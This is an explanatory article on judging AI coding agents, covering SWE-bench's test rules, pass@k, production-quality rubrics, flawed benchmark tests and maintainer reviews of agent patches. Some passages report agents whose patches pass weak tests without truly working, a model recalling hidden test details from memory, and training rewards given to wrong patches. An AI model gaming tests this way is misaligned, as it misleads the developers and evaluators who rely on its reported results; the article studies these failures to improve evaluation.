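# Judging AI coding agents on production quality: functional, robustness and style rubrics

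## How coding agents are tested, and what production quality adds

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code until it reports that the task is done. Researchers have mostly scored coding agents by running tests on the agents' code. A newer kind of evaluation adds a rubric, a list of criteria on behaviour, error handling, design and style. The rubric is meant to show whether the code is fit for production, meaning that a company could run it for customers and keep building on it.

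The model is only half of an agent. The other half is the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs the loop. Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-SWE*, describe a typical one. The harness sends the model its instructions and a list of tools: a command line, a way to read and write files, and connections to outside services. The model picks an action, the harness carries it out and returns the output, and this repeats until the model prints a completion marker or an hour has gone by. A score always belongs to the pair. When Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, ran GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's own harness, Codex, it solved 43.5% of their tasks. The same model solved 38.0% inside a minimal harness that offers nothing but a command line. (The margin of error is about three points either way on both numbers, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.)

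### One task from request to verdict

Django is a widely used Python framework for building websites. Someone once opened an issue (a report on GitHub, the site where Django's developers keep their code) saying that its username check accepted names ending in a line break. Django compared each username with a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches the end of a text but also the spot just before a final line break. The developer fixed this by changing only two lines of one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the fix.

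SWE-bench, the benchmark that set the pattern for testing coding agents, includes this episode as a task. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's whole folder of code) as it stood before the fix. Most of the work is finding the right two lines, since the Django repositories in SWE-bench hold about 6,400 files on average. A capable agent might search for the name of the username check, open the file, confirm the bug by trying a name with a line break, change the pattern and try the name again. Once the agent stops, only its patch, the set of changes it made to the codebase, counts toward the result.

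The agent never sees the hidden tests, which Django's developers wrote to go with the human fix. For this bug, a useful test submits a username with a line break at the end and checks that Django refuses it. The evaluation program restores the repository to its old state, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch, runs the tests and reads the log, without any person looking at the code.

### The SWE-bench rule

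*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task started as a pull request, a developer's proposal to merge changes into a project. The benchmark uses only pull requests that the project accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.

The relevant tests for each task were run twice, once without the human fix and once with it. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it went on a list named FAIL_TO_PASS, which shows whether an agent's patch fixes the problem. Tests that passed both times went on a list named PASS_TO_PASS, which shows whether the patch breaks anything that already worked. An agent solves the task if every test on both lists passes with its patch applied. A test missing from the log counts as a failure.

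The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. Both lists include only tests from files that the original pull request touched, so the rule does not catch damage that only other test files would reveal.

Jimenez and colleagues gave names to the six possible outcomes for a patch:

| | All PASS_TO_PASS tests still pass | Some PASS_TO_PASS tests now fail |
|---|---|---|
| All FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass | Resolved | Breaking resolved |
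| Some FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass | Partially resolved | Work in progress |
| No FAIL_TO_PASS test passes | No-op | Regression |

Only attempts marked "resolved" earn credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) also follows this rule, treating partial fixes, patches that break other features and attempts that produce no valid patch as equal failures. The rule is harsh on near misses, but it makes the verdict unambiguous and easy to compute.

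### Pass@1

A model's output varies from run to run, so one attempt per task makes for a noisy score. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that pass all required checks, often averaged over several runs. It is the simplest case of a more general measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by making n attempts at each problem, counting the c attempts that pass, and computing

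pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all turn out to be failures. With k = 1 the fraction is (n − c)/n, and the whole expression shrinks to c/n, the plain share of attempts that passed.

Suppose an agent tries two tasks three times each. It passes the easy task every time and the hard one once. Its Pass@1 is 67%, the average of 3/3 and 1/3. Its Pass@3 is 100%, because it solved each task at least once. But it passed all three attempts on only half the tasks. On SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 in Codex had a Pass@1 of 43.5% but passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of the tasks. The 29.2% probably matters more to anyone who depends on an agent daily.

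### A script that works until something goes wrong

Suppose a shop keeps its customers' names and email addresses in one online service and wants them in a new one, which sends its newsletter. The owner asks a coding agent to write a script that copies all contacts from the old service to the new one. The agent might produce the following.

```python
import requests
from settings import OLD_SERVICE, NEW_SERVICE

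def copy_contacts():
    contacts = requests.get(OLD_SERVICE).json()
    for contact in contacts:
        requests.post(NEW_SERVICE, json={
            "name": contact["name"],
            "email": contact["email"],
        })
    print("Copied", len(contacts), "contacts")

copy_contacts()
```

The `get` line fetches the list of contacts from the old service. The loop sends each one to the new service, and the last line of the function prints how many there were. A hidden test could set up two practice services, put three contacts in the old one, run the script and check that the same three appear in the new one. The script would pass this test.

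The test covers the happy path, the course a program takes when every input is valid and every service it calls responds. The example is invented, but benchmarks contain similar tasks. In one APEX-SWE task, the agent has to fetch new contacts from EspoCRM, a customer database, send each a welcome email and write the time into the customer's record.

A reviewer, the colleague who reads a change before it goes live, would send the script back. Some complaints would be about defensive coding, which means writing code on the assumption that inputs will be malformed and other services will fail. If the record for customer 301 of 500 has no email field, the script crashes at `contact["email"]`. The new service then holds 300 contacts, and the shop has no record of where the copying stopped. If the shop runs the script again, it crashes at the same customer and may well duplicate the first 300 contacts,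 since the code doesn't check whether a contact already exists. The reviewer would also want a timeout on both calls, because without one the script can wait forever on a service that has stopped responding.

The script is worst at error handling, which is what a program does once something has gone wrong. The new service can refuse a contact by replying with an error code, which `requests.post` returns and the script ignores. The final message counts the contacts fetched, not the contacts saved, so if the new service refused all 500, the owner would still read "Copied 500 contacts". A reviewer would ask for a check on every reply, another try after a temporary failure, and a list at the end of the contacts that were not saved. Retrying can create a duplicate if the new service saved a contact but its reply was lost, so the script should look for an existing contact with that email address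 before it adds one.

The remaining complaint is about modularity, the division of a program into parts that each do one job, so that a developer can change or test one part without affecting the rest. The function above fetches, converts and sends in one loop, so if the shop switches to another newsletter service, a developer has to rework the loop. With three small functions, the developer could replace just one, and could test the conversion step without a network connection. Many good programmers would leave a script this short as it is, but they would be much more concerned about a silent failure to save 500 customers.

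### From a reviewer's complaints to a rubric

A criterion is one statement about the work that a grader can judge on its own, such as "the script reports a failed upload". A rubric is the full list of criteria for one task. Raghavendra and colleagues describe theirs as a checklist of self-contained checks, each with a yes or no answer that does not depend on the others. Kottamasu and colleagues sort criteria into three categories, and the contact script fits them quite well:

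| Criterion | Category |
|---|---|
| Every valid contact in the old service appears in the new one | Functional |
| Names and email addresses arrive unchanged | Functional |
| The script skips a contact without an email address and carries on | Robustness |
| Every call to a service has a timeout | Robustness |
| The script reports a failed upload | Robustness |
| A second run creates no duplicates | Robustness |
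| Separate functions fetch, convert and send the contacts | Style |
| A short comment explains how to run the script | Style |

Functional criteria cover required behaviour under normal conditions. Robustness criteria cover the handling of errors and odd inputs, and style criteria cover organisation, documentation and local conventions. A criterion's category can depend on the task. If the owner had asked for a script that runs every night, "no duplicates" would be a plain requirement and so a functional criterion. Kottamasu and colleagues grade style only where the agent patches an existing codebase, because a project's conventions matter to the people who maintain it. They would not grade the style of a new script like this one.

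Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes three kinds of grader that can apply the criteria: code, language models and people. Tests, which are code graders, are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid solution that takes an unexpected form. Human graders set the standard but are slow. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that an expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt at reproducing a machine-learning paper. A language model can grade unfamiliar code against a criterion as loose as "separate functions", but its answers can change from one run to the next, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders.

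According to Anthropic, evaluations of coding agents typically use tests for correctness and a model grader with a rubric for overall quality. The weight given to the rubric varies a lot. In APEX-SWE, Gemini 3 Pro reads the final patch and the execution logs and grades each criterion separately, but these grades don't affect the leaderboard, which ranks models by Pass@1 alone. SWE Atlas includes refactoring tasks, which involve restructuring code without changing what it does. An agent passes one of these tasks only if the tests pass and the patch meets every mandatory rubric criterion. Several of those criteria concern modularity, such as whether the agent moved duplicated code into one shared place and deleted the old copies.

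### From single functions to rubrics

Before 2021, researchers mostly scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues argued for running the code instead, and released HumanEval, 164 handwritten problems that each call for a single Python function and have 7.7 tests on average. In 2023, SWE-bench extended testing to whole projects. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, working from files chosen by a search program and with no way to try out its changes. SWE-agent, which the SWE-bench website calls the first agent-based system for software engineering, then reached 12.47%. By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks vetted by engineers, was 80.9%, though OpenAI had by then audited the hard tasks and found many of them faulty. Long rubrics written with experts arrived in 2025. In April,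 PaperBench applied 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria to code that agents had written to reproduce 20 research papers. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria in total, and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each one adds or subtracts points. Kottamasu and colleagues cite HealthBench when they introduce their own rubrics for code. Their benchmark was one of several that applied rubrics to everyday software work in 2026, along with SWE Atlas and Senior SWE-Bench. Senior SWE-Bench reports a "basic" solve rate and a "tasteful" one that also counts design preferences and a model grader's verdict on taste. In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate of the four models compared, 56.8%, but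 the lowest tasteful rate, 15.9%.

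## Why code that passes its tests can still be weak

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Most programs can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so even a large set of tests covers only a sample. Developers test the cases they think of, but software in production often breaks on cases nobody anticipated.

### What the tests leave out

Suppose the contact-copying script faces three hidden tests. The main one copies three contacts, as before:

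```python
def test_copies_every_contact(old_service, new_service):
    old_service.contacts = [
        {"name": "Ana", "email": "ana@example.com"},
        {"name": "Ben", "email": "ben@example.com"},
        {"name": "Chloe", "email": "chloe@example.com"},
    ]
    run_script()
    assert new_service.contacts == old_service.contacts
```

The `assert` line checks that both practice services hold the same contacts at the end. Another test starts with an empty old service and checks that the new one stays empty. The last test uses names such as "Zoë" and "O'Brien" and checks that they arrive unchanged. The script passes all three.

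All of these tests stay on the happy path, and the new service starts out empty. Nobody has to decide this. It is just how the simplest practice service behaves. Real services and real owners are less predictable:

| Event in production | What the script does | What a test for it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The new service accepts a connection and never answers | Waits, with no error message, until someone stops it | A practice service that never replies, and a time limit |
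| One old record has no email field | Crashes partway through the list | One incomplete record among the valid ones |
| The owner runs the script again a week later | Adds every contact again, unless the new service refuses duplicates | Two runs in a row, then a count |

A developer could write the three missing tests in an afternoon, but someone has to think of the events they cover first. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE* that whoever writes the tests for a pull request already has the fix. The tests therefore tend to guard against the return of one bug and are not designed to reject every other wrong solution.

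*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The issue was a request for a curve-fitting function that handles missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The project's test had missing values in both. An agent built by IBM wrote a patch that removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists no longer had the same length. The patch passed the project's test, but it stops with an error when only x has a missing value.

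Tests sometimes check how code handles errors but not whether it works normally. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a task that required a new cache, a store of recent results, but whose tests covered only the error cases. A patch could pass with a read function that always reports finding nothing and a write function that does nothing.

Structure is a different matter, because no extra input would help. Suppose the agent had pasted the copying loop three times, once for each of three mailing lists, and left an unused function at the bottom of the file. Every test would give the same result as for a tidy version, since the outputs are the same. The cost comes later, when a developer fixes a bug in one copy of the loop and doesn't notice the other two. (Mutation tests, which plant bugs in code to see whether its tests fail, can show how thin a set of tests is, but they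 don't measure structure either.)

### What training on tests rewards

Developers use tests to train coding agents as well as to score them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard recipe for coding agents, in which a patch receives a reward only if it passes all the tests.

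GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares attempts at the same task with each other. Suppose a model writes the contact script eight times, and five versions pass and get a reward of 1 while three fail and get 0. In its simplest form, GRPO subtracts the average reward, 5/8, from each attempt's reward, so a passing version gets 1 − 5/8 = +3/8 and a failing one gets −5/8. If two of the passing versions also set timeouts and check every reply, they still get +3/8, the same as the other three. Training makes all five more likely, without favouring the two better ones. If all eight versions pass, each gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the model learns nothing from the task, however much the versions differ in quality.

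Training a model only on test outcomes does not reward error handling that no test exercises. How much this gap matters in practice depends on how much the training tests miss, and they seem to miss a lot.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked for false positives, meaning wrong patches that pass the tests, among 1,854 distinct passing patches. A small model had written the patches for tasks from SWE-Gym, a training collection. A patch counted as a false positive only if two AI models judged it wrong and a script showed that it changed behaviour that the human fix left unchanged. They found that 26.1% of the patches were false positives. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of these verdicts by hand, and one agreed with 10 and the other with 12, so the figure may be somewhat high, although the rule also misses incomplete fixes. Liu and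 colleagues used an AI agent to write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 training tasks, and on 5,351 of those tasks such a patch received the full reward.

It's much less clear how these rewards affect a model. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on 4,889 tasks with their original tests and another on the same tasks with stronger tests. After 200 training steps, the copy trained with stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified, while the other never got past 55.5% in its first 350 steps. But most of their comparisons rest on a single training run. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment three times and found no detectable difference. That may be because they had strengthened the tests on only 143 of 512 tasks, and the new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives.

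Both teams measured success with more hidden tests, so neither experiment shows whether the trained models set fewer timeouts or wrote messier code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, notes a similar gap for verbosity. Reinforcement learning plausibly makes models write longer code than necessary, but the studies behind that idea did not examine code quality directly.

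A model that gets no reward for error handling when it trains on tests won't necessarily stop writing it. Models learn from a great deal of careful human code before this training begins, and some developers now add rubric scores to the reward. It is reasonable to infer that training on tests produces fragile code, but these experiments don't establish it.

### Bad patches that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how many failures SWE-bench misses because it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They took the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran every test file in each project. They ignored tests that gave unstable results with the human fix, and failures over coding conventions alone, such as stray spaces. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. Counting those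 as failures lowers the agents' scores by 4.5 points. One failing patch, from the agent CodeStory, changed how Django encodes session data (the information a website keeps about a visitor), and Django's existing decoding function couldn't read the result.

The projects' own tests catch those bugs, as long as someone runs them. To find others, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write tests that pass with the human fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. These tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't settle the other 51. From the certain cases, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

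One of the 22 came from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, and a user had reported that it also rejected ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This fixed the reported problem and passed the tests, but with evaluation off, SymPy would now accept points with imaginary coordinates.

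In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from something only the agent had added. In 13 of those, the agent had explicitly handled more situations, for example with an extra safety check. Only 4 patches differed because the agent had left something out, so the sample as a whole doesn't fit the idea that agents simply omit whatever the tests don't require. Even these old agents (OpenHands, one of the three, ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024) wrote defensive code, but they were not very good at telling where it belonged.

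Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests, and two authors checked the cases where an agent's patch and the human fix gave different results. They found 36 tasks with too few tests, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified, which 93 developers had helped to vet. On those 26 tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests.

They also found that the program that reads the test logs misread tests whose entries ran over several lines. The weak tests and the faulty log reader had let through 345 wrong patches across Verified and Lite, a smaller set of 300 SWE-bench tasks. Correcting for both changed 11 of 45 ranks on the December 2024 Verified leaderboard. The top two agents fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

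SWE-ABS strengthens the tests of SWE-bench Verified, partly by writing plausible but wrong patches and keeping the tests that reject them. The new tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed before (2,184 of 11,041), according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). But stronger tests can also be flawed. The SWE-ABS team found that on 53 of the 500 tasks, some of its new tests required behaviour specific to the human fix, and it had to revise or remove those tests before it could trust the results.

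### Good patches that fail

A check that rejects good work produces a false negative. OpenAI looked for these in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

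One task is to add type annotations to the diagrams a tool draws of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution with a different function name fails before the tests start. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three separate issues in a SymPy function. The description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed that one and failed on the other two.

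OpenAI chose tasks that its model kept failing, so the 59.4% flaw rate is a poor guide to the other 362 tasks. But even if all of those were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would have serious flaws. According to Kadam, the leading system still reached 97.0% by September 2026. A system can hardly score that high unless it guesses or remembers details that the task descriptions leave out.

OpenAI found signs of memorization in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included, from memory, roughly which version of Django had introduced it. Passing tests this way is weak evidence of good engineering.

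OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision, while five engineers independently reviewed each one. The agents and the researcher counted 200 broken tasks and the engineers counted 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The two reviews disagreed mainly over tests that check too little. This was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review found it in 4.1%. Such tests seem to be harder to spot than unfair ones, perhaps because a pass looks less suspicious than a failure.

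In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released a repaired version that fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, more than OpenAI had called broken. The largest group, 247 tasks, had defects in the grading software or the test environment. On another 141, the tests required something that the instructions didn't state. The team gave each repaired instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, and kept it only if that engineer's solution passed.

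Of the 34 tasks whose tests checked too little, one was kept with an added assertion and the other 33 were discarded, because the project's engineers did not write new tests. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain. The repair made the tests fairer but added no check on code structure, so a patch full of duplicated code can still count toward that score.

False negatives also affect training. Zhang and colleagues found that 1,091 of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks had a test that could reject a correct fix. On one task, their model failed all eight attempts, then passed seven of eight after they added one sentence to the description. When the tests reject only some correct patches, training favours those that happen to match unstated details. A sloppy patch with the right function name can then earn a higher reward than a well-built patch without it. After the team repaired or removed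 flawed tasks, models trained on the remaining set scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro.

### What people found when they read the patches

The audits above check whether a patch works. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, also check whether it is mergeable, meaning good enough to accept as it stands. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI agents can do, compared the two standards in its *Research Update*. The study used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test data. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours.

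An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the tasks in a basic harness. It passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of its attempts (with a margin of error of 19 points either way). METR's researchers then picked one attempt per task at random and reviewed 15 of these patches by hand. None was mergeable as it stood. All 15 had at least three of the five kinds of problem that the reviewers looked for:

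| Problem | Among 11 patches that failed the tests | Among 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable. For the four patches that passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task, and the minimum was 15. The agent's instructions included running the project's style checks, but most of the patches still had style errors.

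One of the three patches METR describes in detail added a function to stdlib that cuts a string without splitting an emoji in half. The function worked, and the human-written tests for it were thorough. But the agent wrote its own code to count characters when the library already had a function for that, and it added unnecessary type checks. The patch also lacked adequate tests, proper documentation and correct formatting. The reviewers estimated that fixing the patch would take 15 minutes.

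Another patch added a stdlib function that applies an operation to every element of a list. Its core code was fine too, but it had the same three gaps in tests, documentation and formatting, and needed an estimated 30 minutes of work. The third patch, for Hypothesis, was meant to support type aliases, which are alternative names for data types. It ignored any custom rule a user had set up for an alias, so it failed two of the hidden tests. It also lacked tests and documentation, and needed an estimated 20 minutes of work.

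None of the 15 patches was mergeable, but this is limited evidence about code that passes its tests, because only four of the patches had passed. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, not the projects' maintainers, and METR calls their time estimates very rough. Both projects have stricter standards than most software, so a company with looser documentation rules might have accepted some of the patches.

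METR (2026) answered several of these objections with a larger study in March. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

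The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much a merge decision depends on who makes it. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. With this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests; without it, the gap is 35 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

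Some rejections were about style or a project's standards. In others, the maintainers found that the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem, as Wang and colleagues also found by running more tests. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, most of the change was from patches that failed the tests to patches that passed but had poor code quality. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

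The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found only one task where the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch. This result and OpenAI's 59.4% measure different things. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, and they looked only at tasks where a strong model kept failing. The maintainers checked whether each failed patch was good, and a patch can be bad even if the test it failed was unfair.

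METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. It also notes that the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models, since the August study had found tests missing in 14 of 15 patches. Scores from maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but this difference largely disappears when only the best model of each period is counted.

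All five models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. METR thinks better prompts could probably fix many of the quality problems, but Kadam's experiments from October 2026 give some reason to doubt that. On four models, adding instructions about quality to a single request increased the number of maintainability problems that an automatic code checker found and barely changed the scores from AI judges. Kadam also found that, among thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code. But on SusVibes, a benchmark of security in real projects, the leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

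## How the criteria are written

A rubric is a list of predictions about the faults an agent might introduce in one task, so its quality depends on how well its author knows the codebase and how many different correct patches the author can imagine. For example, METR found that an agent working on stdlib had rewritten a character counter that the library already had. Anyone who knew stdlib well could have predicted this fault and written a good criterion for it, "Reuses the library's character counter", before any agent started work.

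### The authors

Engineers write most of these rubrics, but some have worked much more closely with the code than others. Kottamasu and colleagues report that on APEX-SWE, experienced engineers who worked on a task also write its rubric. For the benchmark FrontierCode, Lu, Pan and colleagues (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026) recruited more than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task. Staff engineers, who rank above senior engineers at most technology companies, wrote the benchmark sudo L7. Of its 60 tasks, 38 use private code from three companies (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, *sudo L7*, 2026). Every task starts from a point where a leading model failed, so the benchmark is hard by design, and its pass rates don't estimate how often agents fail at ordinary work.

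Maintainers have an advantage in writing criteria because they know what they would reject. But METR's March study showed that merge decisions depend a lot on who makes them, so one maintainer's rubric probably contains some preferences that another maintainer of the same project doesn't share.

### One claim, judged alone, open to several solutions

Scale AI, the company behind SWE Atlas, keeps its manual for human rubric authors private, but it has published its instructions for a rubric-writing AI agent in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026). Those instructions are probably the clearest public statement of what a criterion should look like.

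Each criterion should evaluate one thing, and the instructions say that most criteria containing "and" can be split. If a criterion reads "sets a timeout and reports refused contacts", a "no" doesn't show which half the agent missed, and an agent that did one half gets the same grade as one that did neither. Bundling also makes a rubric stricter than it looks, because the SWE Atlas grader is instructed to answer "no" if any part of a criterion fails.

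A criterion also has to make sense without the rest of the list. The instructions require the author to assume that the grader sees only the problem, the patch and that one criterion. So instead of writing "Uses the helper mentioned above", the author has to name the helper and its file. Two criteria should not penalise the same fault, because an agent would lose credit for it twice.

The hardest requirement is to allow for solutions that the author didn't think of. OpenAI's audits showed that hidden tests often reject such solutions, and a careless rubric can do the same. SWE Atlas addresses this partly with a rule that examples in a criterion are not requirements. If a criterion asks for a shared package "such as" `pkg/writers/buffer/`, an agent that puts the code in `pkg/util/bufpool/` still passes. In sudo L7, nearly every criterion has an elaboration, a note on which solutions the grader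 should accept.

Published criteria don't always meet these standards. One functional criterion in APEX-SWE is "Mutex must be locked before reading current values". A mutex is a lock that stops two parts of a program from using the same data at once. The criterion names one way to prevent a clash, so a patch that prevented it by other means would fail on a literal reading. In SWE Atlas, a mandatory criterion for some tests of k6, a load-testing tool, requires the agent to check a count with a function called `assert.Equal`. The same testing library has `require.Equal`, which makes the same comparison and then stops the test if it fails. (The task did ask the agent to follow existing test patterns, which may be the author's reason.)

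### Tying a criterion to one repository

"Follows the project's conventions" is a poor criterion for a grader that doesn't know the conventions, so whoever writes the criterion has to look them up and include them. In *Agentic Rubrics*, the same model wrote criteria for one bug twice, with and without access to the code. The criterion written without access checks whether the patch changes the file "that contains HTML generation logic". The one written with access checks whether the patch changes the `KeyboardTransform` class in `transforms.py`. A grader can check the second criterion quickly. But the added precision can also make it less fair, because it rejects a good fix made in a different class.

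Lu and colleagues give a better example, from a C++ project called jsonschema. The task is to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in the program. Some warnings run over several lines, and a criterion requires the whole message to go through the new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through `LOG_WARNING` and wrote the others straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test of the current output wouldn't detect the difference. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will end up there.

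Some criteria add nothing to the tests. In one SWE Atlas task, the agent has to move part of k6 into a new shared package, and the rubric has 18 mandatory criteria. Several only check that the package contains the functions listed in the instructions, such as `NewCollector`, which the hidden tests already call. The criteria about the old code are more useful. For instance, the agent has to delete the old `tracingEnabled` method so that no leftover copy confuses the next developer.

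### A rubric for the contact script

The eight criteria given earlier for the contact script were good enough for a reviewer who could ask questions. A model grader needs something tighter. Suppose that the shop keeps its scripts in one repository, and that all of them write their messages with a function called `log_event`. The rubric could then look like this:

| Criterion | Category |
|---|---|
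| After one run, every old contact with an email address is in the new service | Functional |
| Each copied record matches the original | Functional |
| A contact without an email address does not stop the run | Robustness |
| No call to either service can wait forever | Robustness |
| One brief network failure does not leave a contact uncopied | Robustness |
| The script's messages identify every contact that the new service refused | Robustness |
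| A second run creates no duplicates | Robustness |
| The code that reads the old service does not depend on the new one | Style |
| Messages go through `log_event`, as in the shop's other scripts | Style |

The earlier list required "separate functions" to fetch, convert and send the contacts. The new version requires that the shop can replace its newsletter service without changing the rest of the code, which is the benefit the reviewer wanted. A script with two functions or a small class can now pass. The `log_event` criterion is deliberately narrow because it is the shop's convention, and an agent can discover it by opening any other script.

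A single criterion such as "Handles errors properly, with try/except and three retries around `requests.post`" would be a bad replacement for the two criteria about network failures and refused contacts. Graders could interpret "properly" however they liked, and the sentence combines at least two requirements. It would also reject a script that retries twice or leaves retrying to a library.

Worse, a script can meet the criterion and still have the bug that the reviewer cared about most. In Python, `try` and `except` catch exceptions, which are errors that interrupt the program, and a refused contact doesn't cause one. A script with `try`, `except` and three retries could still report 500 copied contacts after all 500 were refused.

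The fix is to describe what the owner should experience and to put each demand in its own criterion. "One brief network failure does not leave a contact uncopied" does not prescribe a number of retries. "The script's messages identify every contact that the new service refused" applies however the script detects a refusal. An elaboration could add that a list of names or email addresses meets this criterion but a total alone does not.

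### How benchmarks sort their criteria

The three categories in the table come from APEX-SWE. In half of its 200 tasks, called Integration tasks, the agent has to build something that connects several services. In the other half, called Observability tasks, it has to find and repair a fault in an existing codebase using logs and developers' chats. Only the Observability rubrics include style, since new code has no project conventions to fit. Omitting style is reasonable for a throwaway script, but people have to maintain new systems too, and the Integration rubrics give no credit for making that easier.

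FrontierCode starts from a different question, which is whether the maintainer would merge the patch. Its criteria fall along six axes:

- whether the patch solves the problem
- whether it breaks anything that worked before
- whether it passes the project's build, lint and style checks (lint tools search code automatically for likely mistakes)
- whether the agent's own tests capture the desired behaviour
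- whether the patch changes only what it needs to
- whether the code is readable, well designed and in line with the project's conventions

The fifth axis, scope, has no counterpart in APEX-SWE. A maintainer has to read every changed line, so a patch that also tidies up ten unrelated files is a nuisance even if each change is an improvement.

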